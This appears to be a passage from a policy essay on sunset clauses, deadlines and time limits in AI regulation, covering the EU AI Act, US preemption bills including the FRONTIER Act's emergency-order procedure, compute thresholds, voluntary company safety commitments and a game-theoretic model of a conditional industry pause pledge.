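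The EU has also delayed much of the act without ending any of it. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, so legislators moved the start to December 2, 2027. For companies, those sixteen months are much the same as if the rules had lapsed. But because the EU moved a performance deadline, the duties will start in December 2027 unless those who want a further delay find the votes for it. If the rules had lapsed, their supporters would have to pass them again.

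China's rules for chatbots and image generators are called interim but have no end date. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect on August 15. The word "interim" suggests that the agencies expect to replace the measures, but they stay in force unless the agencies do so. Replacement can take decades in China, where interim regulations on value-added tax took effect in January 1994 and a permanent law replaced them in January 2026. A label like "interim" could give the same reassurance that Bar-Siman-Tov sees in the word "temporary", without ever requiring another decision.

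### The ten-year pause on state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI.

Supporters presented the moratorium as a breathing space. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* quotes Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, who told a House hearing that lawmakers should not rush and that "taking a time out" was important. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, later said it was never meant as a long-term solution. According to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), Obernolte said the goal was to show that the federal government needed to act first, before conflicting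 state laws piled up.

Ten years is a long time in AI; OpenAI did not exist ten years before the House vote. The pause on state AI laws would also have outlasted at least four Congresses, and nothing in it required any of them to write federal rules. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the pause would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

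Supporters of the AI pause had cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objected that the tax act, unlike the pause, covered one well-defined activity and had a sunset clause. The point about scope is fair, but the point about the sunset clause is weak, since the AI pause also had an end date and Congress eventually removed the tax act's.

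In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to halve the pause to five years and add exceptions, but Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the pause, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also recounts. Opponents objected mainly that the pause covered almost every kind of state AI law while Congress had no national rules to offer, and a shorter term addressed neither complaint.

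### Three years for nearly everything

Obernolte tried again with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and on June 4, 2026 they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its three-year preemption of state laws and three-year federal duties would end at about the same time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but let states regulate how people use them. The displaced laws would have included those in California, New York and Illinois on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general AI models.

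In return, large developers would have had to publish plans for avoiding catastrophes and accept audits from "independent verification organizations", private firms with a federal license to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have overseen the auditors, and its funding could have risen from the current $15 million a year to as much as $100 million.

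According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wrote in an op-ed that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. That seems inconsistent with the three-year limit on most of the draft. The same draft would have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to 2035, so the sponsors did not oppose long terms in general.

#### The case for a short trial

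*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the time limit on preemption as "forcing Congress to remain engaged" as courts decide cases and the technology changes. This is Gersen's argument that legislators choose better on a second vote because they know more by then.

The argument suits this draft quite well. Bullock found no consensus on which state laws the draft would displace, because no earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating". If judges read the phrase more broadly than Congress intended, an end date would limit how long the mistake lasted. The federal government has also never licensed private firms to audit AI developers for catastrophic risk. If the auditors approved everything their clients did, the end date would give Congress a scheduled occasion to replace them.

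The draft's main critics opposed it despite its end date. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake". A three-year measure could be a mistake on that scale only if Congress kept renewing it or if the three years mattered enormously, and Carson may well have believed both.

#### Unwinding the system

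The Cato Institute, objecting from the other side, worried mainly that Congress would build an elaborate system of audits, licenses and expert staff and then let it lapse almost at once. It argued that the system would be subject to "volatile political winds", and that a failed renewal could erase whatever had been achieved in the three years.

A rough timetable supports the objection. Under the draft, audits would begin a year after enactment and recur every six months, so each developer would go through four or five before the rules ended. If Congress needed seven months to renew the rules, as the EU did for the last extension of its message-scanning exception, it would have to start in month 29, with results from about three rounds of audits, all carried out by firms new to the job. As with the assault weapons ban, legislators could reach the deadline before the policy had time to show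 its effects.

Cato's fear about the federal center is less convincing. The center already exists without a statute, and Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire. If the law had lapsed, the center would probably have survived as an office that tests models and writes voluntary guidelines. But it would have lost its power to license auditors, and developers would no longer have had to hire them.

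Having the preemption and the duties expire on the same date might have made the duties more likely to be renewed. Developers want relief from state laws, so they would have a reason to support renewing both, even if the duties included paying for audits. But if developers persuaded Congress to extend the preemption alone, the duties would still expire.

### Preemption with no end date

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on AI developers that govern what they disclose, who audits them and which incidents they report. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply their general laws to developers.

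This narrower preemption would be permanent. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no end date for the federal duties either. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Carson's group ARI, criticizes the bill for having no sunset on preemption, "permanently tying the hands of states on AI laws".

When they introduced the bill, the sponsors gave no reason for dropping the date. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, includes statements from all six, and none mentions the change. Trahan did praise "a single, clear national standard to build on", and a standard that may expire in three years is hard to build on.

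The most likely explanation is that the preemption was narrowed in exchange for lasting longer. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* attributes the narrowing to seven weeks of feedback, and reports that the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, now backed the bill. The group evidently cared more about how much the preemption covered than about how long it lasted. Bullock had written that swapping the states' catastrophic-risk laws for federal equivalents would be "a very reasonable compromise". If Congress replaces each displaced law with something at least as strong, the states lose less and have less need for an end date.

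#### A gap at the start

The permanent version would block state laws before the federal requirements took effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no later start date for preemption, so California, New York and Illinois could not enforce laws already on their books once the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules. ARI expects the market for auditors to take years to develop.

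The 180 days are a performance deadline, so missing it would leave the preemption in place. Agencies do miss such deadlines, as California's privacy agency did. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, wants the bill to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. That would tie the start of preemption to the completion of the federal rules, giving everyone who wants preemption a reason to get them finished.

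#### Reviews and an obsolescence test

The bill relies mostly on review clauses to stay up to date. The Under Secretary would review the rules on safety plans every year. A second review, every two years, would cover the size and computing-power thresholds that determine which developers the bill covers.

The provision on auditors is more unusual. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license on finding that new technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete. This directly addresses the worry about outdated rules, and nobody has to guess years ahead when a method will stop working. But if the Under Secretary never checks, an auditor could keep using obsolete methods.

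| Law or bill | Time limit | What happens if nobody acts | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah AI Policy Act | Repeal on July 1, 2027 | The act ends | In force |
| EU AI Act | Regular reviews; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | The act continues and the duties start | In force |
| China's interim measures | None | The measures continue | In force |
| Pause on state AI laws | Ten years | States regain their powers | Dropped in July 2025 |
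| Great American AI Act draft | Three years for most major provisions | Preemption and federal duties both end | Part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | None for preemption; 45 and 90 days for emergency orders | Preemption continues; orders lapse | Not passed |

### Emergency orders that lapse

The FRONTIER Act would set strict time limits on one power, the Secretary of Commerce's authority to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

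The government had already improvised something similar. On June 12, 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newly released model Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers to be sure of complying. Bullock criticized the order because it rested on powers that nobody had designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The bill would put a procedure in place of such orders:

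1. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
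3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary has to prove that the evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, or seven days after the decision on the hearing if that comes sooner. The Secretary cannot issue another for substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different.
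5. While the provisional order is still in effect, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding that the risk is real and imminent. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary must decide on it first.
6. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point.

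The early steps leave little time to spare. If a developer requests a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40 and the final order must follow within five days. If the developer requests a hearing on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the provisional order lapses by day 38.

#### Why renewal would be hard to make routine

Most of the renewals described so far took almost no effort. Utah, for example, only had to change one date. Under the FRONTIER Act, keeping a model off the market for a year would take one final order and three renewals, each with its own written finding.

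If the Secretary had published methods for testing models, the staff would have to apply them again for each renewal. The finding would go to four congressional committees within three days and, with some redactions, to the public. The developer could challenge each renewal in court. Between renewals, the Secretary would have to lift the order if the danger passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it.

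A determined Secretary could still sign nearly the same finding every 90 days. The court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and judges applying that standard usually defer to officials on technical questions. Congress would receive the papers but would not vote. The procedure therefore does more to prevent an order from continuing through inattention than to stop a Secretary who wants to keep it in place.

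#### If the danger outlasts the process

Suppose a model can help people make a biological weapon and its developer has no fix. The Secretary issues a provisional order and then a final one, but the department misses the 90-day deadline, perhaps because of a government shutdown, and the final order lapses. A new final order requires a provisional order already in effect, and a new provisional order requires materially different facts. If nothing about the model has changed, the Secretary may have no way to restrict it again, even though it is still as dangerous.

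The bill's emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from another improvised order. But if a deadline were missed, the developer could put the model back on sale the same day, and the only fallback would be a new act of Congress.

Even a small chance of failure adds up over repeated renewals. If a justified order has a 5 percent chance of lapsing at each renewal, the chance that it lapses at some point during the first year, with three renewals, is

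1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 percent.

Over two years, with seven renewals, the chance of at least one lapse is about 30 percent. The 5 percent chance per renewal is invented, but it matches the figure in the earlier calculation, where an expiry date on a safeguard did more harm than good. A mistaken order could also cost a developer billions in lost sales, and a rival could profit from it. Still, even a short lapse in a sound order could allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

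A developer might also argue that an order can't be renewed because the suspended model no longer presents an imminent risk. The rule on lifting orders sensibly avoids this problem, because its test is whether the model would present such a risk *if the order were lifted*. The rule on renewals lacks those words. A court would probably read the two rules together, but drafters could easily remove the doubt by adding them.

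The bill could also deal with missed deadlines without making orders permanent. It could let the Secretary issue one more provisional order on the same facts after an accidental lapse, or keep a final order in force for two more weeks while a renewal is under way. Either change would keep public safety from depending on whether someone filed a document on time.

### Bills that run out of time

The FRONTIER Act must become law before the current US Congress ends on January 3, 2027, because bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress. Its sponsors introduced it 164 days before that date.

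The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September. Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*, reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the main committee, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not come until the following year. By then the bill will have expired, so the committee could vote only on a new one.

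Other AI bills are in the same position as the FRONTIER Act. Members of Congress had introduced dozens by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees approved eleven during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump also opposed regulation, so a bill that passed both houses could still have met a veto (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

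Canada lost its main AI bill in much the same way. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends the session and all unfinished government bills. The House of Commons can vote to revive such bills in the next session, but an election was called the day before that session was due to open. The AI bill had many critics, but it lapsed without being voted down.

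Bills that die this way resemble constitutional amendments that lapse, but they are far easier to revive. One member can reintroduce a bill unchanged on the first day of the new Congress, without the two-thirds vote that a lapsed amendment needs.

The end of a Congress also serves most of the purpose that the Supreme Court gave for ratification deadlines in *Dillon*. The House and Senate must approve a bill within the same two years, so votes cast decades apart cannot add up to a majority. A seven-year ratification deadline on a federal AI bill would have no effect, because the bill would expire at least five years earlier.

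Starting again may even help the FRONTIER Act. Drawing on a New York Times report, Faisal (2026) writes in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Frank Pallone, who favors stronger oversight, will likely replace Guthrie. Trahan and Obernolte have already released a revised outline. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue to undergo outside evaluations, and let the government order corrections when developers leave serious risks unaddressed.

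## Time limits on AI standards, company commitments and agreements

Rules for AI also come from technical standards, company promises and international agreements. Standards and promises are usually easier to change than a statute. An official may be able to change a number in a standard without a legislative vote, and a company can drop a promise by editing a web page. A treaty is harder to change, but it binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it.

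### The computing-power threshold

Several AI rules apply only to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations. This threshold began as a stopgap in October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models above it until the Commerce Department chose better criteria. The department was then supposed to keep those criteria up to date. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the AGORA policy database now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. California later used the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, and the FRONTIER Act would apply it nationwide.

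By the end of 2026 the number was out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the largest Claude models may well have used more.

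Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has trained one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it would have to publish a transparency report only when it released a frontier model. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, would need no report even if it matched the best models in the world.

A fixed computation threshold can fail in two ways. Ordinary models may grow past it, as Dickinson and Frazier fear, and better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, which can put them below it. The FRONTIER Act addresses only the first problem. According to the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the bill lets officials "increase, by rule" the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Officials could release developers from the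 bill's duties, but they would need Congress to restore those duties for capable models that had fallen below the threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a bill with the lower threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Anthropic and Sacks may both be right, because the lower threshold would cover more of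 the dangerous models and more of the harmless ones.

The lower threshold would also become outdated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would therefore offset about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

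### Expiry dates, scheduled updates and triggers

In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) criticized the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, asking what would happen if better algorithms reduced the computation that a capable model needs. They also expected developers to split their models into several products that each stayed just below the threshold. But they wrongly claimed that the act has no provision for updating it. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it.

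Scheduled reviews are the usual way to keep technical standards current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and its national members vote on whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO's rules call for withdrawing a standard if fewer than five countries use it. ISO also publishes provisional specifications for urgent needs. These last six years at most, after which ISO either turns them into full standards or withdraws them.

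A five-year limit suits a standard that describes procedures. ISO's standard for managing AI inside an organization came out in December 2023, and its advice on who should be responsible for what may still be sound in 2028. A computing-power threshold needs a shorter limit, because if algorithms improve sixfold every year, they improve nearly 7,800-fold in five years.

A third approach comes from aviation. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. A tool's approval lasts as long as the tool and its environment stay the same. If the environment changes, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant has to requalify whatever the change affects. A change of any size matters only if it alters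 the link between the tool's output and the safety goals.

Zietsman wants documents that govern AI systems to work the same way. Each would name the events that end its validity, a maximum time between reviews in case none of those events happens, and the person who must start the review. The paper promotes Zietsman's own framework for such documents and gives no evidence that triggers lead to better decisions than dates. It also deals mostly with a company's instructions to its AI systems, not with law. But the DO-330 test fits the computing-power threshold well, because the threshold was only a stand-in for danger and better algorithms make it a less accurate one even if the number stays the same.

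The table applies each approach to the threshold. The last row is a combination that drafters could try.

| Approach | How it would work | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | The threshold ends after two years | No model counts as a frontier model, so the duties stop | Safeguards end because of a stale definition |
| Scheduled update | Officials reconsider the number every year | It stays at 10²⁶ | The review can become a formality |
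| Trigger | A review starts when a model below the line matches the best models above it | It stays at 10²⁶ | Officials need figures that companies keep secret |
| Expiry with a stricter fallback | The number drops to 10²⁵ after a year unless officials justify keeping it | More models come under the rule | Small developers bear the burden of official delay |

Secrecy is a serious obstacle to a trigger based on training computation. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude's training took, and they learned otherwise only because Anthropic chose to publish. A trigger would therefore have to come with a duty to report training computation to the government, even for models below the threshold.

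The fallback in the last row uses the reversion point to give both large developers and startups a reason to press officials to finish the review. If officials missed the date, the rule would temporarily cover too many models, which is usually easier to fix than a dangerous model that no rule covered.

### Whether company promises last by inertia

A statute can outlive its usefulness because repeal is hard. A company can change its own promise without winning a majority vote, so inertia probably does not protect company promises in the same way.

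In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It also promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computation and at least every three months, combining a trigger with a time limit much as Zietsman recommends. In October 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval to six months. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that one company's pause would do little good if less careful rivals kept going.

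OpenAI has also loosened its rules. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which it had released in December 2023. The revision removed persuasion from the abilities that the company tracks as severe risks and let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

These changes are hard to judge as a group. Experience may have shown that three months was too short for useful tests, and a policy is worse if the company can never correct its first attempt. But giving up the promise to pause was more than a correction, because that promise was potentially the most burdensome. Both companies also cited competition as a reason for flexibility, though competition doesn't make a safeguard obsolete.

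Seven companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more signed in September and Apple signed the next year. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The text had no end date, but the companies meant the promises to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than the best models of mid-2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

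No signatory seems to have formally withdrawn. Anthropic removed a mention of the commitments from its website in early 2025, but after a watchdog group noticed, the company said it still stood by them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories on their public disclosures. The average score was 53 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have protected their weights without describing how, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

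The 2023 commitments seem to have stayed in place through a fairly harmless kind of inertia. They put little burden on companies, partly because nobody enforced them, but promises that could have stopped a company from training a model were changed within about two and a half years.

The earlier test for expiry dates leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a company would drop an outdated promise 80 percent of the time without an expiry date, and renew it 30 percent of the time with one. The term (1 − b − r) is then 1 − 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.1. The date would raise an outdated promise's chance of surviving from 20 to 30 percent, and sound promises could still lapse.

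### Whether a promise should have an end date

If companies already abandon burdensome promises early, an end date may seem to make things worse by giving them a respectable way out. A company can let a promise expire without comment, whereas dropping an open-ended one invites questions. Rivals and investors can also plan for the date. And a safety promise may matter most later, when models are most capable and companies give up the most by holding back.

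There is also a reasonable case for short commitments. A company's board may refuse to make a permanent promise in a field that changes every few months, but agree to one that lasts two years. The company also has less excuse for breaking a short promise, because circumstances have less time to change.

There is only weak evidence for this. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The promise failed despite its fixed term, but one case isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI would have made the promise without one.

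A rough calculation shows how much more reliably companies would have to keep promises with end dates for them to last as long as open-ended ones. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance each year of dropping an open-ended promise. It will keep the promise for 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, full years on average. If an end date cuts the yearly chance to 10 percent, the company will keep a two-year promise for 0.9 + 0.81, or about 1.7, years on average and a three-year promise for about 2.4. Even a large improvement in reliability therefore doesn't make up for a two-year limit unless the company often renews the promise.

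The percentages are invented, but they suggest that when a promise costs a company money, the greater risk is that the company will abandon it early. An end date makes the most sense when a company would otherwise promise nothing.

### A delay, a wait and a pause

In November 2026 Anthropic took three steps with quite different time limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the company's voluntary actions "first steps" towards a law that would slow AI development, and hopes to formalize them over time.

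As a first step, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as willing to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Training will start unless someone at Anthropic objects in January.

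The company also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The rule, which Anthropic calls an experiment, does not expire after 14 days, because a new wait begins with each such model.

Third, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. The pause has no end date, so it continues if nobody acts, and the people who want a release have to argue that the filters are good enough. This is the strictest default of the three, but also the vaguest, because Anthropic decides when the filters have improved enough.

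The three would not slow AI progress equally. Lifland (2026) gives estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because other research continues during the delay, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

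Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. The difference between a single delay and a recurring one is easier to trust than the figures themselves, because a recurring wait slows every round of improvement.

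Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post that quotes the announcement, one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to their later training as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. With a set date, people can at least ask in January what happened, but there is no obvious day to ask about a pause that depends on better filters.

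OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a condition that would be easier to measure. Kaplan describes the idea as a set of "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Loss is precise, but it doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A company could make its models much more capable through that training without reaching the next limit.

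Anthropic took all three steps nine months after it dropped its standing promise to pause. The company was evidently still willing to hold back by choice, but rivals and the public can rely less on such a choice than on a promise.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

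None of these terms sets an end date. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them whether or not that happens. Their promise also doesn't end once such a law is in place, unlike the 2023 commitments, which were supposed to.

The accord's deadlines came later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These are performance deadlines, so the accord will continue even if a company misses one.

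A deadline for hiring an auditor is probably the right kind for a promise this new. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in much the same way. With so little holding the companies to their word, the immediate danger is that they never carry it out. An end date would not address that danger, but a deadline for hiring an auditor at least makes a failure visible.

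### A treaty waiting for ratifications

None of these promises needed a minimum number of parties to take effect. Treaties often need one, which makes them the closest match to constitutional amendments.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened a convention on AI for signature. Countries that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, above all when public authorities use them. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among those that signed on the first day.

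The convention can take effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU could count toward the five but not the three, since it isn't a member. Once that happens, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification came on March 10, the three months would end on June 10 and the convention would take effect on July 1.

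Signing went much faster than ratifying. A year after the convention opened, more than a dozen governments had signed and none had ratified.

The convention sets no deadline for ratifications, so it can't lapse for lack of them and could remain pending for as long as the Child Labor Amendment has. But an old ratification does less harm to a treaty than to a constitutional amendment. The argument in *Dillon* for prompt approval depended on an amendment binding everyone, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Even if the fifth ratification took until 2040, no country would be bound without its consent.

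Early ratifiers can also change their minds, since treaty practice generally lets a country withdraw its ratification before a treaty enters into force. The effect of a state withdrawing its ratification of the Equal Rights Amendment, by contrast, is still disputed. Once the convention is in force, any party can leave with about three months' notice. The convention would not end merely because fewer than five parties remained, since under the general law of treaties the minimum number matters only for entry into force unless the treaty provides otherwise.

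A ratification deadline would therefore add little to this convention, and it could end a treaty that countries were approving slowly but in good faith. A deadline would be more useful where the burden on each party depends on who else joins.

### A pledge that needs four companies

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because rival AI companies had made no such promise. A company that fears being the only one to slow down might sign a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign too.

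Suppose six companies are considering a pledge to wait 60 days before they use a new frontier model in their own AI research. The pledge is void unless at least four sign by June 30. A company that waits loses progress worth 10 units, but it also makes the world safer, which is worth 3 units to each of the six companies, including itself. If k companies wait, each of them gets 3k − 10, and each company that doesn't wait gets 3k.

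| Companies that wait | Result for each one | Result for each company outside | Total for all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | None outside | 48 |

No company would wait alone, since it would lose 7. If the pledge takes effect only once four companies have signed, an early signer risks nothing. Once three have signed, a fourth company gains 2 by signing and gets nothing if the pledge fails.

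But a company does even better, with a payoff of 12, if it stays out of a pledge that four others have signed. Without a deadline, each company can keep waiting for another to become the fourth signer. The June 30 deadline ends the waiting, because a company that still holds out that day may cause the pledge to fail.

A company may hold out anyway. Suppose three companies have signed by the last day, and the other three must decide at the same moment without consulting each other. Let q be the chance that each of them signs. A company that signs has an expected payoff of 2 + 6q. One that doesn't has an expected payoff of 24q − 9q², because it gets 12 if one of the others signs, 15 if both do, and nothing if neither does. The two payoffs are equal when q is about 0.12. If all three companies sign with that probability, the chance that none of them signs is (1 − q)³, or about 69 percent. The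 pledge then fails, even though any one of them would have gained by signing.

Requiring all six companies to sign would remove the temptation to stay out, since no company could benefit from the pledge without joining it, but it would also give each company a veto. If each company independently had a 20 percent chance of refusing for its own reasons, all six would sign only 26 percent of the time, while at least four would sign 90 percent of the time. Requiring four signatures is safer if some companies might refuse whatever the terms. Requiring six is safer if all the companies are willing to sign but tempted to leave the commitment to the others.

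If the last three companies talked openly before the deadline, they could agree on who signs. But competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, so they would probably want government approval first.

The date in this pledge is a ratification deadline. If only three companies have signed by the end of June 30, the pledge lapses and they have no obligations. If four have signed, the date has no further effect, and they keep waiting 60 days for each new model until they agree to stop. Limiting how long the pledge lasts would require a separate clause.

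The drafters should also decide what happens if a company leaves. If one of four quits, the other three each get −1 and have a reason to leave too, but under the treaty rule they would still be bound. The pledge could instead include a clause suspending it whenever membership falls below four, so that no company has to keep waiting while most of its rivals do not.
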